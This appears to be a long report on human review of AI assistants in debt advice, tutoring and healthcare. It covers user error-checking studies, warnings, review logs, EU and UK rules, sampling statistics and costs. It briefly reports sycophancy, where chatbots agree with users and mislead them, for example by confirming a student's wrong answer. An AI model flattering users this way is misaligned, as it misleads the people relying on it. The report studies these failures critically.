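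According to a post published by the SLSA, the UK's Socio-Legal Studies Association, a legal reviewer needs the sources and their dates, an understanding of the system's limits, the power to reject an answer or refer it to someone else, and a record of what she saw and did. Dates matter because court fees and benefit rules change, so a draft that accurately quotes an official page can still be wrong if the page is out of date.

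### Is unreviewed advice better than none?

Every arrangement that requires a professional's approval depends on having enough professionals. Citizens Advice gave advice to 2.8 million people in 2024, and its clients wait longer when supervisors are busy. Some people who cannot get through will ask a chatbot that nobody supervises. In its response to a review of AI in financial services (*Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*), the charity reports that more and more consumers use and trust AI for financial advice. It thinks accurate advice could benefit them, but it has seen answers that lack nuance.

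The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, answers the public directly, using only guidance published on the government's website. Its accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In a survey, 73% of users found it useful, and some people said it had saved them a call to a government department.

Accuracy may be below that average in some subjects. Tax Adviser reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried a smaller set of tax questions and found the answers less reliable. The magazine also warns that users may rely on an answer's opening statement and ignore the conditions that follow. They are still responsible for any tax mistakes that result.

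General chatbots can make errors that cost people money without anyone noticing. The Open Data Institute tested several AI models on more than 22,000 artificial questions about public services. One small model gave a wrong answer about Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, its answer was that only the guardian of a child who had died could receive the benefit. If a grandmother raising her orphaned grandchild believed this, she would not apply, and no official would have the chance to correct her. The leading models are much more capable, but this kind of error is just as hard to discover when they make it.

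Where reviewers are available, the delay can be short. Caddy's supervisors returned answers in about four minutes, and patients who dealt only with Alan's GPs typically waited 4.8 minutes for each reply. Few people would be worse off for waiting that long. The people who are seriously worse off are those who get no answer because there are too few reviewers.

Suppose 100 people contact the debt charity in a week, and its assistant is right 90% of the time. The charity's supervisors can review 60 answers and correct half the errors they contain. With compulsory review, 57 people get a right answer, three get a wrong one and 40 get nothing. Without review, 90 get a right answer and ten get a wrong one. Dropping review produces 33 more right answers and seven more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

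Explaining "final notice" probably passes that test, since a small misunderstanding would do the client little harm. Giving a court deadline probably does not, because someone who trusts a wrong date may lose a case he would have defended if he had read the form himself. The comparison also changes if the 40 people who get nothing from the charity ask a public chatbot instead. They would receive unreviewed answers anyway, possibly from an assistant that has less information about debt and cannot pass them to an adviser when the conversation turns to suicide.

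## Can students and people seeking advice check the assistant themselves?

When a pupil asks ChatGPT for help with homework, a patient describes a rash to it, or someone gives up waiting for a debt adviser and asks a public chatbot instead, nobody else reads the answer before they do. Software may flag a conversation about suicide, but it will not detect a wrong deadline or dose. In most consumer use, only the user has a chance to catch such a mistake.

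### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output "for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", including human review "as appropriate", before they use or share it. Users also agree not to treat the output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. A woman asking about her own painkillers would have to review the answer herself or take it to a pharmacist, whom she could have asked instead.

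Users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission until they are 18. Children as young as those in the first Eedi trial are therefore responsible for checking the assistant's answers themselves. In that trial, qualified teachers checked every message for them.

If a user misses an error, he bears most of the loss. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and limits its liability to $100 or what he paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI includes the same checking clause but promises "reasonable skill and care" and preserves consumers' statutory rights. A British debtor who lost a case because the assistant gave him the wrong deadline might have a better claim than an American one, though OpenAI could reply that he had agreed to check.

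OpenAI's *Business Terms* place a similar duty on organisations that build on its models, making them "solely responsible" for evaluating the output. If the debt charity assigns no reviewer, its client does the checking in practice, and he may not know that nobody else is doing it.

### Students who learn from wrong answers

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners check a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, used it while working through practice problems. They also had an online textbook, a search engine and a button under every answer for reporting problems, and they earned a small bonus for using the button.

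A learner had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university press release. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the scores suggest most were misled. The study was quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

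The planted errors were directly relevant to the practice problems, so the gap shows the harm on a topic that the chatbot gets wrong. If a chatbot explained one topic in 20 incorrectly, a student's course average would fall by less than two points. Her teacher might never notice, but she would finish the course with a false idea of that topic.

Li and colleagues planted the errors, so their result does not depend on how good the underlying model was. A newer assistant makes fewer mistakes, but that is no reason to expect students to catch more of the rest.

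Many participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed. This strategy works best for students who already know the material, and they need the chatbot least. Suppose a chatbot describes the median as the sum of the values divided by how many there are, which is the mean. A student who knows the difference will look it up. A student who has never heard of the median has no belief that would conflict with the answer, and one who already confuses the two will feel confirmed in the mistake.

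Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors, while non-native English speakers and those with little experience of chatbots were less likely to. Errors lowered scores most among women and people who knew little about the subject. Tiffany Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots out of the first lessons on a topic and allow them later, when students are preparing for a test. That would protect beginners from the errors, but it would also take away help when they have the most questions.

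Some errors are much easier to see than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the feedback mentioned birds and fish when the question was about dog and cat owners. A student would probably notice this and lose a few minutes at most. A convincing but wrong explanation of a concept is more harmful because nothing prompts the student to question it. An operator that relies on students to report problems will therefore hear about obvious errors more often than convincing ones.

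Knowing the subject helps people catch errors, but they still miss many. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors, though rating videos of lessons is very different from learning statistics.

### Patients and clients

Patients who consult a chatbot may have many errors to catch. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team evaluated 888 chatbot answers to 222 patient questions. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama 3, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones probably do better.

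Lay readers seem to be poor judges of AI-generated medical answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) asked participants to rate answers without telling them whether a doctor or an AI system had written each one. Participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who is actually ill may be more careful than a study participant, but has no more medical knowledge with which to spot errors.

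A study of legal advice found a similar result. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared answers from ChatGPT-4o and UK lawyers to 18 legal questions. Participants rated their willingness to act on each answer from 1 to 9, and half of them knew who had written it. People could tell the two apart but still favoured the model's advice, so they apparently did not prefer it just because they mistook it for a lawyer's. The preference was a mistake only where the model's advice was worse, which ratings of willingness to act do not measure.

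Users can also cause errors by leaving out information. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study of language models as medical assistants for the public. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants had often given the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model had sometimes produced misleading answers. The researchers concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care, because neither standard tests of a model nor simulated conversations predict the problems that arise with real users. Omissions also make answers harder to check, because users cannot find out what they forgot to mention by rereading the answer.

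Some personal problems have no right answer to check against. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell when people rely too much on an assistant for life choices. They also warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A woman who asks whether to leave her job may find the assistant's answer persuasive because it repeats what she already thought.

### When checking is easier than answering

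People mostly ask an assistant about things they do not know, so they often lack the knowledge to judge its answer. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. A pupil who cannot solve 3x + 7 = 22 can still test a proposed solution using only arithmetic. If the assistant gives x = 6, she works out 3 × 6 + 7, gets 25 and knows that the answer is wrong. The correct answer, x = 5, gives 22.

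However, a check like this can miss errors it doesn't test for. Suppose the equation is x² = 5x and the assistant answers x = 5. Substitution gives 25 on both sides, so the answer passes, but x = 0 is also a solution. If the assistant gave 1 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, dividing both numbers by 1 would reveal no error, because 1 is a common factor, but the highest is 3. And when an assistant turns a word problem into the wrong equation, its solution may fit that equation but not the original problem.

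People seeking advice can occasionally make a check like this. The debtor can compare a deadline with the date printed on his court form, if he knows where to look. The woman with the kidney condition can compare a dose with the maximum on the packet, but that is the usual maximum and may be too high for her. If the assistant tells the debtor that his debt is too old to enforce, he has no simple way to check. He would need to know the legal time limit, when it started and whether anything he did restarted it.

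Asking the assistant whether it is sure is the quickest check, but one of the least reliable. In a database course that Bo, Kumar and colleagues studied, students often asked a chatbot questions such as whether option C was correct, and its tendency to agree sometimes misled them. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a preliminary study of beginners fixing machine-learning code with a language model, also raises the concern that the model may reinforce beginners' mistaken ideas, even when they engage with the task.

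Users know some things better than any reviewer could, such as when a letter arrived or which medicines they take. An operator could therefore have the assistant list the facts it has assumed and ask the user to correct them. For example, it might have assumed that the court form came this week and that the client lives in England. The client could correct any mistakes in these facts without knowing any law, but someone else would still have to check the legal rule. None of these experiments tested such a list.

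### What warnings change

Many chatbots display a reminder that they can make mistakes. The same reminder appears under right and wrong answers, so users cannot tell from it which ones to check.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A warning makes a student disregard 20 answers she would otherwise have accepted, and she picks them no better than chance. On average, she avoids two wrong answers and loses 18 right ones. If she looks up all 20 instead, she finds the two errors and keeps the 18 right answers, but this takes time. Checking is worthwhile for court deadlines, though few students would do it for homework.

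Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested warnings with 199 students in a Canadian university course on databases (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024). The students answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answers with a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

The tutor was bad at this question, which the researchers had not intended. After students used it, their average mark fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Most had begun with little trust in chatbots' accuracy, but this general scepticism did not protect them.

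| | With reminders | Without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in mark (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Average number of changes to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Average words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 |

Only the difference in message length was statistically significant. The difference in marks was close to significant (p = 0.06), and Bo and colleagues recommend reminders as an easy way to make students rely less on wrong advice. But they measured marks on a single question where the tutor's advice was poor, so anything that made students ignore that advice would have helped. The same reminders might have lowered marks on a question that the tutor usually got right.

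A fair test has to count both how often people fail to correct an assistant's wrong answers and how often they fail to adopt its right ones. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) does this for students using a language model in game theory. It also separates the right answers that students passed over because of their own ideas from those they passed over after an error by the model had influenced them. A wrong explanation can therefore do further damage if it leads a student to reject a correct one.

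Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the statistics experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* by testing a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A student who stops believing the chatbot still has to learn the material from another source, and may not do so.

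Li and colleagues also tried shorter answers, which helped learners detect errors of logic, presumably because a gap in an argument is easier to see in three sentences than in three paragraphs. Shorter answers did not make learners consult other sources more often, so they may help less with false statements that involve no faulty reasoning. Still, they require no extra effort from students, so they are more practical than most remedies.

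Schoolchildren respond to warnings too, though not necessarily by checking. In *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) gave 252 school students the same maths program, with or without a message that it might make mistakes. Those who saw the message asked for significantly more hints. But the hints came from the same program, so asking for them is not an independent check.

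### Lessons about AI

A more specific approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail, so that they know when to check. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why an earlier attempt at this did not work for language models. One possible reason is that people find some descriptions of a model's weaknesses hard to apply. For example, a pupil may learn that an assistant is unreliable on multi-step problems but not recognise that her homework question is one.

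The paper proposes judging such lessons by whether people can predict the model's errors, rather than by how well they perform with its help. This measure would show whether a lesson had taught them when to be suspicious, even if they could not yet find the right answer. For example, a patient who suspects that a dose is wrong can call a pharmacist without knowing the correct dose.

The evidence that general AI training helps users is as limited as the evidence that it helps reviewers. In the statistics experiment, experienced chatbot users reported more errors than other participants, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

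Many students would also prefer not to check the assistant themselves. Those in the database course asked Bo and colleagues for citations, figures on the tutor's accuracy and guarantees that it was reliable. One wanted any mistakes in an assignment to count against the tutor instead of him. Several trusted the tool because their instructor had approved it. An instructor may approve a chatbot after trying a few questions, while her students assume that she vouches for its answers. If she expects them to check those answers, she should tell them so and show them how to do it in her subject.

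## How is oversight documented, and what does a record prove?

An instructor who tells her students that someone checks the chatbot's answers may later have to show who checked them and how. An operator can keep three kinds of record for this. A review plan sets out what a reviewer must check, who may do it and who gives final approval. A review log records what the reviewer did with each output. In an audit of the log, someone else later checks whether the reviews took place and were any good.

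Suppose a client complains that the debt charity gave him the wrong deadline. The plan shows that an adviser was supposed to check deadlines against the court form, and the log shows that a particular adviser approved this answer at 10.14 on Tuesday. Neither would have revealed the mistake before he complained, but an audit might have.

### Oregon's light approach

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page guide to the state's AI policy, always requires a plan. It calls for a review log only "if deemed appropriate" and an audit only "if deemed necessary". Staff often need no new record, because sending a document, signing it off or closing a ticket counts as approval.

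For low-risk internal work, the reviewer scans the output and verifies facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. For repetitive work, such as using software to read scanned pages, checking a sample may be enough. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that they take responsibility for it, including any errors.

A sent email can reasonably serve as the record of a sign-off, since it identifies the sender and preserves the text, and an extra form would often just duplicate it. But an ordinary sign-off usually preserves only the final version. If an adviser at a charity corrects a deadline in the assistant's draft from 28 days to 14 and sends the letter, the charity's files contain only the correct letter, so nobody reading them learns that the assistant got the deadline wrong. If she sends a wrong deadline, nobody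 can tell from the files whether the mistake was hers or the assistant's.

Oregon's example of light review is also internal government work that doesn't affect anyone's rights. Higher-risk uses need a more detailed account of the risks and safeguards. A tutoring chat is neither internal nor obviously high-risk, so an Oregon agency that offered one would have to decide for itself whether to keep a log.

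### Logging duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act has stricter logging rules, but they mostly cover what the system does. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance once it is on the market, and monitor it in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act does not specify a format.

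Remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database, is the only kind of system for which Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verify the results. A school whose AI tutor counted as high-risk could therefore have every log Article 12 requires and no record of which teacher reviewed a message or what she changed.

The school would still have to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart does not show that it has done so. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what she may decide, when she should intervene, who she can turn to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is advice on proving compliance, and the Act contains no such list.

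The Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety standards*, for schools in England, are closer to everyday tutoring. They require products that pupils use directly to record prompts and responses, and to alert local supervisors when someone tries to reach harmful content. The record includes the conversation but, again, not a reviewer's decisions about it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), focuses more on the reviewer. Its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) covers automated decision-making (ADM), meaning significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer should assess each decision before it takes effect, be able to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant facts. If a college let software grade its exams and an examiner re-marked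 one script in ten, the other nine in ten students would have solely automated grades.

The draft advises organisations to record how the person was involved ("should"), but requires her to act before the decision takes effect ("must").

The draft names personalised learning as something that may affect a person significantly, and notes that a decision with little impact on most people can matter more to a child. An AI tutor that decides alone which topics a pupil may study next could therefore fall under these rules. Most hints and summaries are not significant decisions, so a tutor that rewords a hint probably would not.

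This guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave that summer as the expected publication date for the final version. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, the ICO still called its guidance on AI and ADM "forthcoming". A statutory code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. It must cover children's data, and courts will have to take it into account.

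### One entry in a review log

The following entry is invented, but it follows the case from the Eedi trial in which the AI tutor misstated a pupil's answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | Chat 412, message 6 |
| Model and instructions | Model version 2.1, prompt version 12 |
| Pupil's answer | 3 |
| Draft | Yes, the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2. What do you get if you divide both numbers by it? |
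| Reviewer | Tutor 07 |
| Draft appeared on her screen | 10:14:02 |
| Decision | 10:14:13 |
| Action | Edited |
| Message sent | Yes, the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 3. What do you get if you divide both numbers by it? |
| Reason | Draft misquoted the pupil |

Eedi's trial log recorded the draft, the tutor's action and the message sent, which is enough to calculate the edit distance. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* also uses the edit ratio, which divides that distance by the length of the draft. Here the tutor changed one of 97 characters, so the ratio is about 1%. Deleting an emoji would give a similar ratio, so the log also needs to record why the tutor made the edit.

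Eedi and Google worked out the reasons for the tutors' edits only after the trial. A short menu on the tutor's screen could have collected them at the time. If choosing a reason took three seconds, doing so for all 926 edits would have taken the tutors about 46 minutes in total. Busy tutors might have picked the first item on the menu, though, so an auditor would need to check some of the reasons too.

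An auditor also needs the pupil's answer. Without it, she could still see that 2 is the wrong common factor, but if both numbers were plausible, she could not tell that the draft had misquoted the pupil.

The model version matters because models change quickly. The LearnLM model in the trial was built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models. If an operator's tutors suddenly start editing more drafts, the operator can connect this to an update only if each log entry identifies the model version and the instructions the model was given.

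The trial's published method does not list review time among the logged items. An operator that wants to measure it should start timing when the draft appears on the tutor's screen. A tutor with several chats open may not look at a finished draft for a minute, and timing from an earlier point would count that minute as review.

### What the log can measure

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
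|---|---|
| What share of drafts did she approve unchanged? | The log |
| How much did she change? | The log |
| How long was each draft on her screen? | The log, if it has both times |
| How many wrong messages did she approve? | A second teacher who marks the approved drafts |
| What share of the errors did she catch? | Planted errors, or a second teacher who marks all the drafts |
| How many good drafts did she change needlessly? | A second teacher who marks the edited drafts |

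The second teacher should see the original drafts and the pupils' answers, but not the first tutor's decisions. She will miss some errors too, but the overlap between the errors she finds and those the tutor found gives an idea of how many were missed.

Suppose the tutor caught 12 errors while the chats were running, the second teacher finds 14 in the same drafts, and 8 errors are on both lists. The tutor therefore caught 8 of the second teacher's 14, or 57%. If that is also her catch rate for the errors the second teacher missed, the drafts contained about 21 errors in total:

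total errors ≈ 12 × 14 ÷ 8 = 21

Together the two found 18 different errors, so both missed about three of an estimated 21. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but a subtle error that one teacher misses is likely to be missed by the other too, so the true total is probably above 21 and the tutor's catch rate below 57%.

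An operator that plants errors knows in advance how many there are to find. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. It also tells organisations to log the considerations behind a reviewer's decision and any action she took to override the system, and to have a process for reviewing decisions again if a reviewer proves unreliable. The operator can find the other messages that reviewer approved only if every entry identifies the reviewer.

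### What an approval does not prove

An entry marked "approved" proves that someone using the tutor's account clicked a button, but not that the tutor read the draft. Help Net Security warns that an organisation with ordinary logs may struggle to prove to a regulator, six months later, that nobody altered them. One technical remedy is to give each entry a code calculated from the one before, so that the codes no longer match if someone changes an entry later. This still would not show whether the tutor read the draft, and careless approval is a more likely problem for a tutoring service than forgery.

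Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Adults read roughly four words a second, so the 22-word draft in the example takes five or six seconds to read. A tutor who approved it after one second almost certainly did not read it all. If the draft was on her screen for 40 seconds, she may have checked it against the pupil's answer or been busy with another chat. An operator could also compare review times for drafts of different lengths, because a tutor who reads the drafts will usually spend longer on the long ones, while one who approves them unread will take about the same time for each.

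A reviewer who approves almost everything is harder to interpret. Suppose a tutor is told to change only factual errors and approves 200 drafts in a row. If one draft in 700 is wrong, as the known errors in the Eedi trial suggest, a tutor who catches half of all errors would have an 87% chance of approving all 200. A tutor who reads nothing would be certain to approve them all, so the run is almost no evidence that she isn't reading. If one draft in 20 is wrong, the chance for the tutor who catches half of all errors falls to 0.6%, and the same run is strong evidence that she isn't reading.

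The operator has to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong before it can judge the reviewer, and it can't learn that from her approvals. Comparing her with colleagues helps if the system assigns drafts at random. If most tutors change a quarter of the drafts and she changes none, the difference comes from her, not the assistant. Even then, she may just care less than they do about tone and emojis, so someone should re-mark a batch of her approved drafts before drawing a conclusion.

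According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO says decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Agreement alone does not make a decision solely automated, but a reviewer who has agreed 200 times needs evidence other than those approvals to show that she was paying attention.

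The most convincing evidence of review is something the reviewer could not have produced without doing the work. For example, an examiner can enter her own grade before the screen shows the AI's. An adviser can copy the line with the deadline from the court form into the log, which shows that she opened the form and found the right place. Both methods take time, so they suit exam grades and court deadlines better than maths hints. The adviser might also copy the line without comparing it with the draft.

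A written plan proves even less about what people do, because an employer could name a reviewer in its policy and still rely on the tool alone. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO examined how more than 30 employers use automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

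Any measure also becomes less reliable once reviewers know that their manager acts on it. A tutor warned for approving drafts too quickly can wait five seconds before clicking, and one whose approval rate looks suspicious can make trivial edits, such as rewording a few greetings. Planted errors are harder to game because a reviewer has to find them.

### The cost of keeping conversations

The log entry above contains a child's answer, which also shows what he does not understand. Later entries might include his remark that he is stupid and wants to give up. A patient's log would contain symptoms and medicines, and the debt client's would contain his debts and suicidal thoughts. Without the log, much of this might have disappeared when the conversation ended. Once an operator stores it, staff can misuse it and hackers can steal it.

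Article 26 of the AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. The GDPR, however, allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, and has stricter conditions for health data. It sets no fixed period, so the operator has to choose one and be able to justify it.

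The six-month minimum applies to high-risk systems and is not a reason to keep every homework chat that long. A tutoring service that audits its logs each month could delete most conversations soon afterwards. The debt charity has a better reason to keep its answers about deadlines, because a client may not discover that he has lost his case until long after the chat.

An operator also needs to keep records long enough to answer challenges. For solely automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft, recommends a system that can show the key decision points and the factors considered at each. Organisations must act on a challenge within one month, or up to three if it is complex. A university that deleted its records two weeks after publishing machine-marked grades would have no records to show a student who complained in the third week.

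Pupils and clients can generally ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, which may include a reviewer's comments. A parent could read "draft misquoted the pupil" without harm, but a comment like "guessing again" would be hurtful. Inside the organisation, a tutor needs to see her own chats and an auditor needs a sample, but hardly anyone needs to search the whole archive by a pupil's name.

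Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, although pupils often type their own name or their school's into a chat. Most operators would still need some way to link a record to the pupil, so that if an auditor finds a wrong explanation, someone can find the pupil who received it and correct it.

The log also records the reviewer's work, timed to the second. The ICO's draft describes an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay from his performance data, and treats this as automated decision-making with significant effects. An operator that automatically set tutors' pay from their review times would be in much the same position. Its system for documenting human oversight of the assistant would then be used to make decisions about tutors that no human oversees. The operator can avoid this by having a manager look at the times, read some of the drafts and then decide whether to speak to the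 tutor.

There is therefore a reasonable case for storing less. An operator could keep the times, actions and version numbers for every message, which are enough to calculate approval rates and review times. It could keep text only for edited drafts, reported problems and a random sample of approvals, and delete all other text after a few weeks. The archive would then hold far fewer children's conversations.

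Keeping only some of the records makes rare errors harder to find. If one approved draft in 700 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 65% chance of containing no errors. If a teacher notices in June that a whole class has misunderstood common factors, the messages that could show whether the AI tutor taught them wrongly in March may have been deleted.

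## How much review is enough?

Reading more of an assistant's messages helps only if reviewers notice the errors in them. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules on human oversight assume they do.

### The objection to review rules

Green finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Rules that assume people can do this give governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms. They also make the companies that sell the algorithms and the policymakers who adopt them less accountable for the harm.

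A debt charity could make this mistake when choosing between an assistant that gets 1% of answers wrong and a cheaper one that gets 5% wrong but would have an adviser check every answer. If the adviser corrects 60% of the cheaper assistant's errors, clients still receive 20 wrong answers per 1,000, compared with 10 from the better assistant without any review.

When a client loses his case because of one of those 20 answers, the adviser who approved it is the obvious person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses accidents involving automated systems to show how responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in a moral crumple zone the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

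Catch rates in experiments give Green good reason to worry, but they are evidence against untested review more than against review in general. An adviser who catches 60% of the assistant's errors is unreliable, but her clients are still much better off than they would be with the assistant alone. If the charity had planted errors to measure her catch rate before buying, it would have seen that the cheaper product was the worse choice. An outside body can also test reviewers, which matters because few operators will want to publish a low catch rate.

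Some oversight exists mainly so that someone answers for the result. A named adviser can explain a decision and correct a mistake, even if she rarely spots one in advance. That is a fair reason to have her, provided she has the time and authority to do the job. If she doesn't, the charity is just using her to take the blame.

### What a clean sample shows

Operators that cannot review everything often read a random sample, and Oregon's guide accepts this for repetitive work. Suppose a reviewer reads *n* messages and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

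p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a review of 300 messages finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time.

The formula holds only if the reviewer notices every error. If she catches only a share *c* of them, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*).

| Messages reviewed, no errors found | Reviewer catches all errors | Catches 60% | Catches a third |
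|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

If a perfect reviewer finds one error in 300 messages instead of none, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The upper limit a reviewer can put on the error rate depends on how many messages she reads, and hardly at all on what share of the total they make up. Under a rule to review 10% of messages, a service with 200 messages a month would review 20, and even if all 20 were clean, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. A service with 100,000 messages a day would review 10,000, which is more than most operators need. It makes more sense to choose a tolerable error rate and calculate how many messages to review from that. To show that fewer than one message in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have to read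 5,000 messages without finding any errors.

### What random samples miss

A low average error rate can hide severe errors that affect only a few people. Suppose a service sends 100,000 messages a day, ten to each of 10,000 users. Five of the users are in distress, and each of them receives four dangerous messages. Only 20 messages are dangerous, so a random sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

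Even if the sample includes a harmful reply, the reviewer may not recognise it. For example, a reply that praises someone for finally making up his mind looks harmless unless the reviewer also reads what he decided.

Reading whole conversations gives her that context but makes her more likely to miss all five users. A sample of 1,000 messages now covers only 100 conversations and has a 95% chance of including none of the five. The 1,000 messages also provide less evidence about the error rate than they seem to, because an assistant that misunderstands a user at the start may repeat the mistake in every reply. Applying the formula to the 100 conversations is safer. If she finds no errors in them, up to 3% of all conversations could still contain one.

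An operator can improve its chances of finding severe errors by reading more of the conversations where they are likely, such as very long ones or those that mention a dose or a court date. It still needs to read some conversations chosen at random, because it cannot otherwise find the users whose distress its software fails to recognise.

### What review costs

The following comparison is for a service with 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% are wrong. Reviewers spend 30 seconds on each message, catch 60% of the errors they see and cost £20 an hour. The service's software flags 2,000 messages a day, including 300 of the 1,000 wrong ones. All these figures are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with its own.

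| | Every message | Random 1% | Flagged messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages reviewed per day | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers' hours | 833 | 8 | 17 |
| Cost per day | £16,700 | £170 | £330 |
| Errors caught | 600 | 6 | 180 |
| Cost per error caught | £28 | £28 | £2 |

Reviewing every message would take 139 people, each reading for six hours a day. The random sample takes a hundredth of that work but catches only a hundredth of the errors, so it does almost nothing for users directly. It is useful because it lets the operator estimate how often the assistant is wrong.

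Flagging is by far the cheapest way to catch errors, but the software misses 700 wrong messages a day, and an operator that reads only flagged messages can't know this. Adding the random sample brings the total to about £500 a day, or 3% of the cost of full review.

More than 800 wrong messages a day would still reach users. That may be tolerable for homework hints but not for court deadlines. If 1,000 of the messages give someone a deadline or a dose, the operator could have a person check them before delivery. At a more realistic five minutes each, this would add about £1,700 a day. Reviewing the riskiest 1% of messages fully and the rest lightly seems a much better use of money than spending 30 seconds on every message.

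### Starting with full review

A new service has no track record, so it is hard to judge how much review it needs. One option is graduated release, in which people check every output at first and fewer once the results are good. England's solicitors' regulator took a similar approach when it required Garfield.Law to supervise claims more closely during its launch.

Utah is testing graduated release on prescription renewals. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI checks the patient's identity and asks about side effects, other medicines and allergies. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

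The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases of review for prescription renewals. (All parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft".) For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

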